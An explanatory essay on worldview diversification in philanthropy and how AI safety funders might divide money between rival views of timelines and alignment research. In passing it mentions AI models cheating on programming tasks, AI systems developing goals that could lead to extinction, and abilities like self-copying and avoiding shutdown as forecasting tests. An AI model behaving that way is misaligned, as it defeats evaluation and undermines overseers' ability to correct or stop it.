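# Worldview Diversification: Separate Budgets for Rival Views of AI Risk

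## What does it mean to give rival worldviews separate budgets?

Worldview diversification is the practice of putting significant charitable money behind each rival outlook on how to do good that a funder finds plausible. In its fullest version, each outlook gets a separate budget, and staff spend it by that outlook's own standards rather than merging the outlooks into one estimate and funding whatever scores highest. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, developed the method for choosing between causes as different as malaria, factory farming and engineered pandemics.

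People who fund AI safety research face a choice that looks similar. They disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive and which research would make it safe, and a grant that seems excellent on one view can seem nearly worthless on another.

### Some basic terms

The expected value of a grant is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a 50% credence in rain. People can also have credences in whole worldviews, though these are much harder to estimate than the chance of rain.

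An area has diminishing returns when each further dollar achieves less than the one before. A programme that hands out mosquito nets, for example, might cover the worst-hit districts first and then move on to districts with fewer cases.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The two disagreements in the field that matter most here are over timelines and over what kind of research to do. Timelines are estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A researcher who expects it by 2029 has short timelines, and one who expects it around 2060 has long ones. Prosaic alignment research tries to make AI safe by studying and improving present training methods, mostly by experiment. For example, a team might catch a model cheating on programming tasks and adjust its training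 until the cheating stops. Theoretical alignment research looks for mathematical or conceptual grounds for trusting AI systems, including ones beyond human ability. A mathematician might look for a proof that a certain design of AI will keep accepting correction however capable it becomes.

### One common metric, or a budget for each view

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for AI safety and two projects that could each use all of it. One hires researchers to stress-test today's models, and the other funds doctoral students, who will do their best work in six or seven years. The numbers below are invented and show units of good per million dollars.

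| Project | If transformative AI is close (credence 60%) | If it is decades away (credence 40%) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-testing today's models | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Training doctoral students | 1 | 12 | 5.4 |

With a common metric, the staff first choose a unit of good. They estimate how much each project would achieve if each view were true, and weight those estimates by their credence in the view. Stress-testing comes out at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the students at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4. The staff fund the highest-scoring project first, so stress-testing receives the whole $10 million unless its returns diminish. If the eighth million spent on it would yield only 5 units on the blended estimate, less than the students' 5.4, the rest of the money goes to the students. A funder with a single metric may therefore also split its money, but only when returns fall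 far enough.

With separate budgets, the foundation first decides what share of the money each view gets. It might choose 60% and 40% to match its credences, though it could use other rules. It then gives $6 million to staff who reason as though transformative AI were close, and $4 million to staff who reason as though it were decades away. Each group ranks projects using only its own column. Each also sets its own bar, the lowest return by its own estimate at which it will make a grant rather than save the money. The foundation ends up giving $6 million to stress-testing and $4 million to students without needing the blended column.

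If a foundation scores all grants on a common metric, its credence in each worldview affects every score. With separate budgets, it uses those credences only once, to set each worldview's share of the money. It then spends each share by that worldview's own standards, whether it considers the worldview likely or doubtful.

Both views in this example measure good in the same units, so the blended figure is easy to calculate. Open Philanthropy had a harder problem, because a hen's suffering counts on some of its worldviews but not on others, and there may be no agreed way to convert one worldview's units of good into another's.

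### Karnofsky's essay of 2016

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, set out the method in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may be about facts, morality or method, and in practice these are mixed together and hard to separate.

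Karnofsky's sample worldviews, in a footnote to *Worldview Diversification*, are more varied than the usual contrast between people and animals. One person thinks the welfare of future generations outweighs everything else and so wants to fund work against global catastrophes. Another agrees about future generations but thinks our effect on them is far too hard to predict, and so would fund measurable improvements in the world today. These two people have the same values but disagree about what anyone can know, which is enough to give them different worldviews under Karnofsky's definition.

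Karnofsky took the case against diversifying seriously. He thought that, with perfect information, some worldviews would probably turn out to be much better guides to giving than others. A funder that only wants to maximise expected good could then have reason to spend its whole budget on its best guess. Investors diversify because losing all their money would ruin them, but a foundation whose grants all fail faces nothing like bankruptcy. The best guess also doesn't have to be the most likely worldview. A worldview with a 20% chance of being right would still be the best one to act on if, when right, it led to more than a hundred times as much good as any other.

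He still favoured diversifying when the funder is highly uncertain between several plausible worldviews and would face strongly diminishing returns from putting all its money behind any one of them.

The case for separate budgets depends on being unsure which worldview is best to act on. Some people accept that their favoured worldview may be wrong and still think it is clearly the best one to bet on. Some argue, for instance, that focusing on the far future would be best even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if they are sound. Karnofsky, by contrast, could imagine coming to see any of the leading worldviews as the best one to act on if he thought about it more intelligently, partly because he saw reasonable people who knew the arguments for each view and rejected it. He therefore tended to treat the views as "in the same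 ballpark" of expected value, though he admitted that he found this hard to model formally. This judgement matters a great deal because, by his own account, if one worldview offered opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest, that would probably outweigh the problem of diminishing returns.

On diminishing returns he offered a rough number. He thought that causes such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade or so. Past that level, his intuition was that ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much, in which case spreading money across ten worldviews can beat concentrating it even when one of them looks several times better than the others. (Cash transfers to the global poor were an exception, since he saw little sign of diminishing returns there.)

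The guess about tens of millions now seems too low, at least for AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization spent $157 million on technical AI safety alone in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. The same letter identifies funding and talent as the field's main bottlenecks, whereas the field was once short of useful lines of research. The point at which returns fall off evidently moves as a field grows, so a funder has to keep checking Karnofsky's second condition.

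He added an argument from fairness, based on the deal that people with different values would make before they knew which of them would be rich. He also said that diversifying isn't worth the bother for a person giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

Separate budgets were not yet part of the plan. Karnofsky said that "worldview diversification" did not mean anything as specific as dividing money evenly, and he had no detailed framework for dividing it. In practice, Open Philanthropy roughly compared grants with cash transfers where it could. It tended to make any grant that looked strong by the standards of its own cause and had a reasonable chance of being as good as grants in other causes. At the time it had enough money for every such grant, so it hardly had to choose between worldviews.

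### The budgets of 2018

Open Philanthropy expected its giving to grow substantially, and in January 2018 it published an update on how it would choose between causes. It contrasted a "default approach", which uses one metric for all grants, with an approach that divides the capital into "buckets", each with its own criteria. It expected that a single metric would in effect give all the money to one worldview, which it did not want.

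The update describes three leading worldviews. On the "long-termist" view, a grant's value depends on how much it improves the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. On the "near-termist, human-centric" view, it depends on how much the grant improves human lives over a shorter period, and effects on animals are not counted. The "near-termist, animal-inclusive" view covers the same shorter period but gives animals significant moral weight.

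The tentative shares were as follows:

- at least 50% of all available capital for the long-termist buckets taken together
- something like 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- at least $50 million a year for policy work and at least $50 million a year for scientific research, for the next five years or so
- a substantial but undecided amount for farm animal welfare

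Not all of these budgets represent worldviews. Open Philanthropy wanted the policy and science programmes mainly for practical reasons, such as keeping good advisers and staying able to recognise strong opportunities. The amounts could also overlap, since a grant for pandemic research might serve both the science programme and the long-termist goal.

The procedure for setting the shares relied openly on judgement. Interested staff would each write down their own values for the key inputs, including how much weight they gave each worldview, and then discuss where they differed. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplied the money, had the final say. Open Philanthropy also thought a worldview should receive more when it had outstanding opportunities to fund, judged by that worldview's own standards.

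As a result, the organisation gave up its single benchmark for deciding whether to spend money now or save it, and each bucket would have its own. Worldview diversification had been a general policy of backing several outlooks, and this change made it a system of separate budgets. The system was unfinished, and in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* the organisation called the work on choosing between causes "quite complex" and expected it could take many years.

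### The restatement of 2025

Shortly after the organisation changed its name, Jeremy Klemin listed a new explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, in Coefficient Giving's newsletter. It describes four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. Scientific research had a budget in 2018 for mostly practical reasons, but it is now a worldview in its own right, one that stresses how improvements in discovery build on each other.

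The order of the arguments has also changed. Karnofsky began with expected value and diminishing returns, but was unsure how far it made sense to think in those terms. Coefficient Giving now finds the moral argument most compelling, which is that worldviews may differ over what kind of thing matters, with no neutral scale to settle the question. It therefore generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, though it says it has no precise formula. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. Diminishing returns remain a supporting argument for readers who think the values can be put on one scale after all.

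The organisation applies these separate standards when it chooses grants. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that its global health staff try to translate outcomes such as economic growth or lower lead exposure into common terms and compare grants directly. It finds formal calculation for each grant less useful for goals like reducing the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe, so staff rely on qualitative comparison and ranking.

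The budgets can also grow for separate reasons. In November 2026, Otis Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) funding that brings Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. His reasons are specific to global health: more donors will probably arrive soon, charities need time to expand, and some programmes are very cheap for what they achieve. GiveWell estimates that one recent grant for contraceptive supplies was about 19 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Two months earlier, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that grantmaking had argued for spending more because "transformative AI may arrive soon" and the world is not ready.

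The budgets are only partly separate, though. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes in the March 2026 letter that the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar would do roughly as much good in any of its funds. That approach relies on a common metric, which is in tension with the explainer. Berger also mentions budget decisions in which giving more to one worldview means giving less to another. In practice, Coefficient Giving appears to apply separate standards to most grants and make some comparisons between funds at the top level.

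### The practical reasons

Both Karnofsky and the 2025 explainer give a number of reasons that have little to do with moral philosophy or expected value.

The most important reason for separate budgets is probably option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Hiring grantmakers, building relationships and learning a field take years, so a funder that has already done this in several fields can move quickly when its opinion changes. Berger's letter seems to give an example. He spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and policy, and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. By early 2026 he thought that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Because the organisation had been funding AI safety since 2015, it already had a team and grantees when it decided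 to expand that work. This is the kind of case Karnofsky had in mind, though it is only one case and the funder itself is reporting it.

Learning is another reason to diversify. Karnofsky thought a funder could learn from crowded fields what to support in emptier ones, and could apply lessons from causes with quick results to causes without them. A funder active in several fields can also advise more donors, since many people share its basic values but not its best guess about the top cause. Outsiders such as journalists may also understand the funder's motives more easily when some of its causes are familiar.

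A broad portfolio also makes for a more informative track record. Open Philanthropy often backed projects that it expected would probably fail. If it had put everything into one such cause, it might never have had a success even with good judgement, or it might have got lucky and looked wiser than it was. If it backed ten very different causes and none succeeded, that would be evidence of a mistake. Karnofsky made this claim cautiously, because ten is still a small number of bets and the same people's reasoning informed all of them.

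He also said that diversification helps with morale and recruiting, because staff stay interested when one cause makes no progress for years and the work appeals to a wider range of people. He did not think these benefits alone would justify the method. Coefficient Giving repeats the point and adds that colleagues who reason from different starting points help guard against blind spots.

Most of these benefits come from being active in several fields, so a funder could get them without separate metrics. It could score every grant on one blended scale, keep a minimum team in each field, and still preserve its options and learn across causes. The practical reasons therefore support breadth more than separate budgets. As Karnofsky noted, some of these reasons apply only to an organisation with a public profile and many staff.

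### Where AI safety fits

All the AI safety funding falls under one of these worldviews. Coefficient Giving places most of its work on global catastrophic risks in two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and a fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The division between worldviews therefore affects how much money AI safety receives compared with malaria or farm animals, but it doesn't help decide how to split the AI money between people with short and long timelines, or between prosaic and theoretical research.

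Within that area, Coefficient Giving does spread its funding. Berger describes "a diversified approach to AI giving" that doesn't rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well and favours work likely to be useful in many different futures. He adds that the leadership has been paying more attention to short timelines, and that a new team is preparing for them. But favouring projects that look good across many futures is close to the opposite of giving each view its own budget, which would let a group fund a project that makes sense in only one future.

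Giving short timelines or theoretical alignment a separate budget would thus extend the method beyond what its inventors used it for. Karnofsky's definition allows this, as his example of two believers in future generations shows, and both of his conditions could hold within AI safety. It is less clear whether the moral argument, on which Coefficient Giving now relies most, also applies. In 2018 Open Philanthropy left open how far to treat worldviews as agents with different goals, who might bargain with each other, and how far to treat them as beliefs about the world, to which a funder can assign probabilities in an ordinary expected-value calculation. It is more natural to treat worldviews as agents when one party cares about hens and the other does not than when two researchers want to prevent the same catastrophe but disagree about the decade in which it might happen.

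## Do rival views of AI risk disagree about facts or about values?

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update left open whether to treat worldviews as agents or as beliefs. How much of the original case for separate budgets applies to AI alignment depends on that choice. Splitting the money is a reasonable place to start if two agents want different things and nobody can say whose goal is worth more. But if two researchers share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, a funder can ask how likely each is to be right. Giving each a budget anyway would mean paying for some projects that the funder expects to do less good than others it could fund.

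Two of the main arguments for diversifying are about disagreements over values. Karnofsky's 2016 fairness argument imagines people with different fundamental values, "not just different opinions" about which view would prove right given perfect information. Coefficient Giving's moral argument also concerns disagreements over values, which the organization thinks more information alone can't settle. Neither argument has much force when people disagree only about facts.

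### Measuring in people or in chickens

Moral assumptions can reverse the ranking of two charities. Karnofsky calculated that if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. If a human counts 10 to 100 times as much as a chicken, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar. If chickens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good.

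The 2018 update uses an example to show a problem with averaging these views when a funder is unsure which is right. In the example, a chicken counts 1% as much as a human on the animal-inclusive view and not at all on the human-centric view. Suppose the funder has a 50% credence in each view and must choose between improving the lives of 1,000 people and improving the lives of 300,000 chickens.

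| Unit | Grant for 1,000 people | Grant for 300,000 chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives improved | 1,000 | 300,000 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0) = 1,500 |
| Chicken lives improved | 1,000 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 billion) = about 500 billion | 300,000 |

The billion is an invented figure. Someone who thinks chickens count for nothing can't say how many chickens a human is worth, so the update uses an astronomically large number.

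The credences and the grants are the same in both rows, but the grant for chickens comes out ahead when the funder measures value in human lives, and the grant for people comes out ahead when it measures in chicken lives. If the funder fixes the value of a human life, the two views differ only over the value of a chicken's life, and the animal-inclusive view has more at stake. If it fixes the value of a chicken's life instead, the human-centric view has vastly more at stake. Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to measure in human lives but had no clear principle for doing so. It suggested that the two views might be incommensurable, meaning that they have no shared scale.

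In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains why this happens with values but need not happen with facts. Suppose a funder has decided that only pleasure matters and that a certain kind of brain activity measures it. One human scores 1. Scientists have studied elephants less closely, and think two elephants together are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so promoting their happiness is better than promoting the human's. Further research might change that estimate, but the calculation is not arbitrary.

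Now suppose the funder knows all the facts about elephants but is torn between two moral views. On one view two elephants matter half as much as a human, and on the other they matter twice as much. The same sum gives 1.25 again. But the numbers in a moral view only express how it trades one thing against another, so multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change its recommendations. If the funder does this only to the view that favours humans, the human scores 500.5 and the two elephants score 251, and no fact about the world determines which multiplier is right.

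Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities offers a partial way out in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), arguing that we have good reason to hold human experience fixed. We know how a pricked finger feels, and it feels the same whichever theory about neurons and suffering is true. If welfare is all that matters, the remaining question is the factual one of what hens and elephants feel. A commenter objected that an intelligent alien could hold its own experience fixed by the same reasoning, so human and alien would each conclude that the other mattered more. One reply is that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience, but the result is still odd.

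Shiller also thinks moral theories can share a scale if they overlap enough. For example, one theory might value only pleasure, while another also values personal autonomy but values pleasure for exactly the same reasons as the first. Pleasure can then serve as the common unit.

Open Philanthropy similarly conceded in a footnote that if someone gives animals no weight only because they think animals aren't conscious, ordinary probabilities are the right way to handle the doubt. The two-scale problem therefore affects only the part of a disagreement that would remain if everyone knew all the facts.

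### The scale that most AI views share

People with short and long timelines mostly want to prevent the same thing, so they can measure a project by how much it reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the earlier example of a foundation with $10 million, the blended estimates were 6.8 units per million dollars for stress-testing today's models and 5.4 for training doctoral students. Suppose one unit is a reduction of 0.001 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe. If the foundation chose a unit 1,000 times smaller, the scores would become 6,800 and 5,400, and stress-testing would still be ahead. The foundation would have no reason to rescale only the short-timelines column, because both columns measure the same outcome.

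People can share a common scale without agreeing about everything they value, as long as they accept the same measure of success. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update contains a precedent. People who care about the long-term future disagree about how much animals matter, just as others do. But Open Philanthropy thought it could treat the animal-inclusive and human-centric versions of long-termism as almost the same worldview, because the odds that civilisation reaches a good and secure state were a good measure for both.

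When views share a scale in this way, incommensurability is not a reason to give them separate budgets. Diminishing returns and practical benefits may still be reasons to do so, because those arguments don't depend on incommensurability.

Some evidence suggests that disputes about AI risk are mostly factual. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in spring 2023. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. After eight weeks, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%.

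The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These are all disagreements about facts. The groups may have had similar values, since several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was very high.

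The project asked people for forecasts, though, so it was more likely to find disagreements about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) instead examines the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It covers jobs and personal relationships as well as existential risk, and finds that the main differences are "primarily causal and predictive rather than moral". But the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Neither study looked at funders dividing a safety budget. Such funders mostly agree that catastrophe is worth preventing, so I expect their disagreements to be at least as factual.

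People sometimes describe even a plainly factual dispute as a clash of worldviews. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect gradual change like that brought by earlier technologies (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call these positions worldviews and discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground. A funder can still ask how likely each prediction is to be right.

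Factual disagreements can persist even after long discussion. The participants in the 2023 project barely moved towards each other, although the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31. One of the best tests they found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap on average. The two sides still measure the risk on the same scale, even if a funder who has to decide now may be tempted to treat them as agents who will never agree. Someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right could put the risk at about 10%, although whether to merge beliefs in this way is a separate question.

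### Where values do come in

People can compare their estimates of "the probability of an AI catastrophe" only if they agree on what counts as a catastrophe and roughly how bad each kind is.

Suppose a possible disaster would kill 90% of people, after which civilisation would recover. One project cuts the chance of this disaster by 2 percentage points, and another cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 point. With 8 billion people alive, the first project saves 144 million lives in expectation and the second saves 80 million. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would choose the first. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would probably choose the second, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

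A funder unsure which of these outlooks is right can't average them without deciding how much future generations matter compared with people alive today. The 2018 update gives a personal estimate of easily over 10% for the chance of eventually accepting that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. If the funder averages with a number like that, concern for future generations determines almost every choice. When two projects reduce the risk of the same catastrophe, however, both outlooks can rank them the same way, and the moral dispute then has little effect on how to divide the AI money.

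People also disagree about whether extinction is worse than survival in a world full of suffering. In an example from Tomasik, Jim has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. Someone who gives suffering more weight thinks it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness.

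If both people score the happiness at +10, the second person scores the suffering at −100, and their totals average −40.5. If both instead score the suffering at −1, the second person scores the happiness at +0.1, and the average is about +4. So whether Jim's life looks bad or good on average depends on which score the two people share. A funder that gives weight to both outlooks would have the same problem in deciding whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on preventing terrible futures in which people survive.

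The definitions in the 2023 project show that this choice can matter. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a populous but miserable world didn't count. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low wellbeing, over the next thousand years. On that question, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Some of that agreement must come from the longer period, but a funder who worries about humanity surviving in a bad state would see a much smaller gap between the groups than one who looks only at extinction by 2100.

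AI welfare raises a problem much like the one about chickens. Confining a system or repeatedly retraining it might make people safer but harm the system, if it has any welfare. Whether it feels anything is a very hard factual question, while how much its feelings count compared with ours is at least partly a moral one. Holding human experience fixed helps less here, because we judge what animals feel partly from brains and behaviour that resemble our own. Shiller says he would not endorse simply extending his project's method to non-biological systems.

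In these cases the moral argument for separate budgets does apply, but the budgets it supports wouldn't match the familiar camps in AI safety. Someone with short timelines may care mostly about present people or mostly about future generations, and so may someone who funds theoretical research.

### Disagreements about method

Methodological uncertainty is doubt about how to reason, including how to reason under uncertainty. It was part of Karnofsky's definition of a worldview, and it is common in AI safety. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics tended to distrust such arguments as a guide to the future, but said they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to treat "speculative"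 risks as a separate, lower-priority category. That dispute is about both how likely the risks are and what counts as a good enough reason to act.

Some people favour helping humans now because they distrust explicit calculations about animal minds or the far future. Open Philanthropy thought a blended estimate would beg the question against these people. If a funder gives their distrust a probability and calculates an expected value, it has used the method they object to.

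Suppose, for example, that a long theoretical argument implies one alignment project would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while an experimental project with good evidence behind it would cut it by 0.1 points. The funder is very sceptical of the theoretical argument, giving it a 5% chance of being right and counting the project as worthless otherwise. The blended estimate is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points, so the theoretical project still ranks well above the experimental one. Sceptics object to relying on a figure like 5 points at all, but for any fixed level of doubt, a large enough figure will still put the theoretical project first.

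One reply is that the funder miscalculated. If past arguments of this kind had overstated their effects a hundredfold, it should have cut the 5 points to 0.05, and the experimental project would have come out ahead. The dispute about method then becomes a factual one about track records. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accurate forecasting, and most of their own questions will have answers in 2030. I think this reply works quite well for predictions about the next few years, but less well for theoretical alignment, where the arguments often concern systems more capable than humans and there is hardly any record to check.

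Another reply is that separate budgets don't avoid the problem, because any division of the money implies some weighting of the views. Suppose a funder splits its money equally between theorists and experimenters. The theorists estimate that their last million dollars achieves 2 units of good, and the experimenters estimate that theirs achieves 1. A funder content with this split is acting as though the theorists' units were worth half as much as the experimenters', which is an unstated judgement about the theorists' method.

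This reply seems right to me, but separate budgets still limit how much a large claimed effect can influence spending. If budgets follow credences, an argument with a 5% chance of being right gets 5% of the money, however large the claimed effect, whereas under a blended estimate it could get all of it.

### One calculation or several sub-agents

In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) draws the same contrast for moral theories. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a funder multiplies each theory's score for an option by the funder's credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This is an expected-value calculation with moral theories in place of possible facts, and it needs the theories' scores to be on a common scale.

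Chappell prefers to divide resources among sub-agents, each representing one outlook, roughly in proportion to how credible each outlook is. Each outlook then guides its own sub-agent rather than guiding the funder directly. (Tomasik's preferred alternative is similar, a parliament in the mind whose factions can also bargain.) Chappell allows that maximising might be best for an ideal reasoner, but people make mistakes, and with sub-agents an outlook that never deserved any money gets only a small share. He admits that the choice of shares is somewhat arbitrary and considers this a real drawback.

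This argument relies on the fact that people make mistakes, so unlike the argument from incommensurability, it could apply to people who disagree only about facts. In the earlier example, the foundation had a 60% credence in short timelines and used a single calculation to allocate all $10 million to stress-testing. Suppose a better reasoner with the same evidence would have had a credence of 30%. The table shows how much good each policy does by the better reasoner's estimate, and how much it does if the foundation's 60% was right.

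| Policy | Total good if 60% was right | Total good if 30% was right |
|---|---|---|
| All $10 million to stress-testing | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| $6 million to stress-testing, $4 million to students | 62.4 | 61.2 |

Separate budgets do 5.6 units worse than the single calculation if the foundation's credence was sound, and 17.2 units better if it was badly wrong. But a foundation that suspects such a mistake should already have lowered its credence, and if it has done so properly, the single calculation is still better on average. Chappell's argument therefore holds only if people are bad at correcting for their own errors, for instance because they remain too confident in whatever view they currently favour. This is a plausible claim about human psychology, but it needs its own evidence.

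Chappell had earlier proposed changing the worldviews themselves. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), he argued that it is more reasonable to be unsure how far to trust explicit expected-value estimates than to be unsure whether only present beings matter. He would replace the usual categories with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. AI safety falls entirely under long shots, so this still wouldn't divide its budget. But he also mentions that long shots could be split into moderately and extremely speculative work. That might put some prosaic and theoretical alignment projects in different categories, and their separate budgets would then reflect a disagreement about method.

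Many real disputes are mixed, so the table below sorts them by what they are mainly about.

| Dispute | Mainly about | Is there a common scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI transform the world within a decade or change it gradually? | Fact | Yes. People can give each forecast a probability. |
| How often will advanced AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction? | Fact | Yes. The answer changes the probability of an outcome that both sides want to avoid. |
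| Should funders act on long theoretical arguments that nobody has tested? | Method, and partly fact | Only for people who accept explicit estimates. Track records can help where they exist. |
| Is extinction far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors? | Value | Only after deciding how much future generations matter. |
| Is survival with great suffering worse than extinction? | Value | Only after deciding how to weigh suffering against happiness. |
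| How much should the welfare of AI systems count? | Value and fact | For part of it. What a system feels is a factual question, but its moral weight may not be. |

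## Which decision rules would divide the money?

When rival views measure good on the same scale, a funder can combine their estimates to find which projects do the most good. It may still want to spread its money, either because returns diminish or because it wants protection against being wrong. These two reasons can lead to very different splits.

### How a blended estimate spreads money

Karnofsky made the expected-value case for diversifying with a calculation in which a funder has ten worldviews to consider and enough money for ten equal grants. One grant does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any of the others. Spending ten times as much in a worldview does only twice as much good. Putting everything into the best worldview therefore produces 2 × 5 = 10 units, while making one grant in each produces 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

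The even split does more good than putting all the money into one worldview, but the funder can do better. Suppose the good done by funding a worldview is v × x^a, where x is the number of grants, v is the good that one grant does, and a sets how fast returns diminish. Ten times the money does twice the good, so 10^a = 2 and a = log₁₀(2), or about 0.301.

At the best split, one more dollar does the same good in every worldview's budget, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar. The good done by an extra dollar is proportional to v × x^(a−1). Setting this equal across worldviews makes each worldview's share proportional to v^(1/(1−a)), which is 1 for each ordinary worldview and 5^(1/0.699) = 10 for the best. The best worldview gets 10/19 of the money, about 53%, and each of the others gets 1/19, about 5%. The total good is about 15.7 units.

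None of this requires separate budgets, because the funder uses one scale throughout. The result depends on the size of the favourite worldview's lead. If one grant in that worldview did 9 units of good, giving the favourite all the money and splitting the money evenly would both yield 18 units. If the grant did 100 units, giving the favourite everything would be far better than an even split, and the formula would give it about 99% of the money.

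Karnofsky thought that errors in the estimates strengthen the case for spreading the money. In a footnote to the copy of his essay that Coefficient Giving posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he supposes that one unknown worldview of the ten is actually worth 1,000 units per grant and another is worth nothing. The even split then yields at least 1,008 units. A funder who puts everything into one worldview has a 10% chance of getting 1,000 units per grant, a 10% chance of getting nothing and an 80% chance of getting the expected 5. The average is 104 units per grant, which doubles to a total of 208. The even split now looks nearly five times as good, instead of 1.4 times.

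This result depends on the kind of mistake he assumed. By the same calculation, each of the other nine worldviews has an average value of 100.8, so the possible errors almost erase the favourite's lead. Suppose instead that one unknown worldview is worth 1,000 times *its own estimate*. The favourite then averages 504 and the others 100.8, so the ratio is five to one again and the even split is again 1.4 times as good. A funder who wants to use this argument has to ask whether its errors are about the same size for every view or grow with the estimate.

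### $100 million and two views of alignment

Suppose a funder has $100 million for alignment research. It is 70% confident in the prosaic view and 30% confident in the theoretical view, and for now it treats these credences as settled. If the prosaic view is right, each million dollars of prosaic research does 1 unit of good and theoretical research does nothing. If the theoretical view is right, each million dollars of theoretical research does 3 units of good and prosaic research does nothing. Neither does harm. These figures are invented, and real research usually has some value even if the rival view is right, but the extreme case keeps the arithmetic simple.

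If the funder sets budgets by credence alone, prosaic research gets 70%.

If the funder maximises expected value and returns are linear, meaning that every million does as much good as the last, it spends nothing on prosaic research. A million dollars of prosaic research yields 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units in expectation, while a million of theoretical research yields 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Spending all $100 million on theory yields 90 expected units, compared with 76 for the 70/30 split.

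If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to what the funder has already spent. With x million in prosaic research, the next million there is worth 0.7/x and the next million in theory is worth 0.9/(100 − x). These are equal when x = 100 × 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 43.75, so prosaic research gets about 44%. Each share is proportional to credence multiplied by stakes, meaning how much the work achieves if its view is right.

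Research may well have roughly logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* describes a field with many separate problems, some of which take hundreds of times as much work as others. If the hard problems are no more valuable on average, and researchers solve the easy ones first, each doubling of total effort brings the same additional benefit. He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. It also fails when one discovery is worth far more than the next, which could be true of theoretical alignment if progress there depends on a single decisive result.

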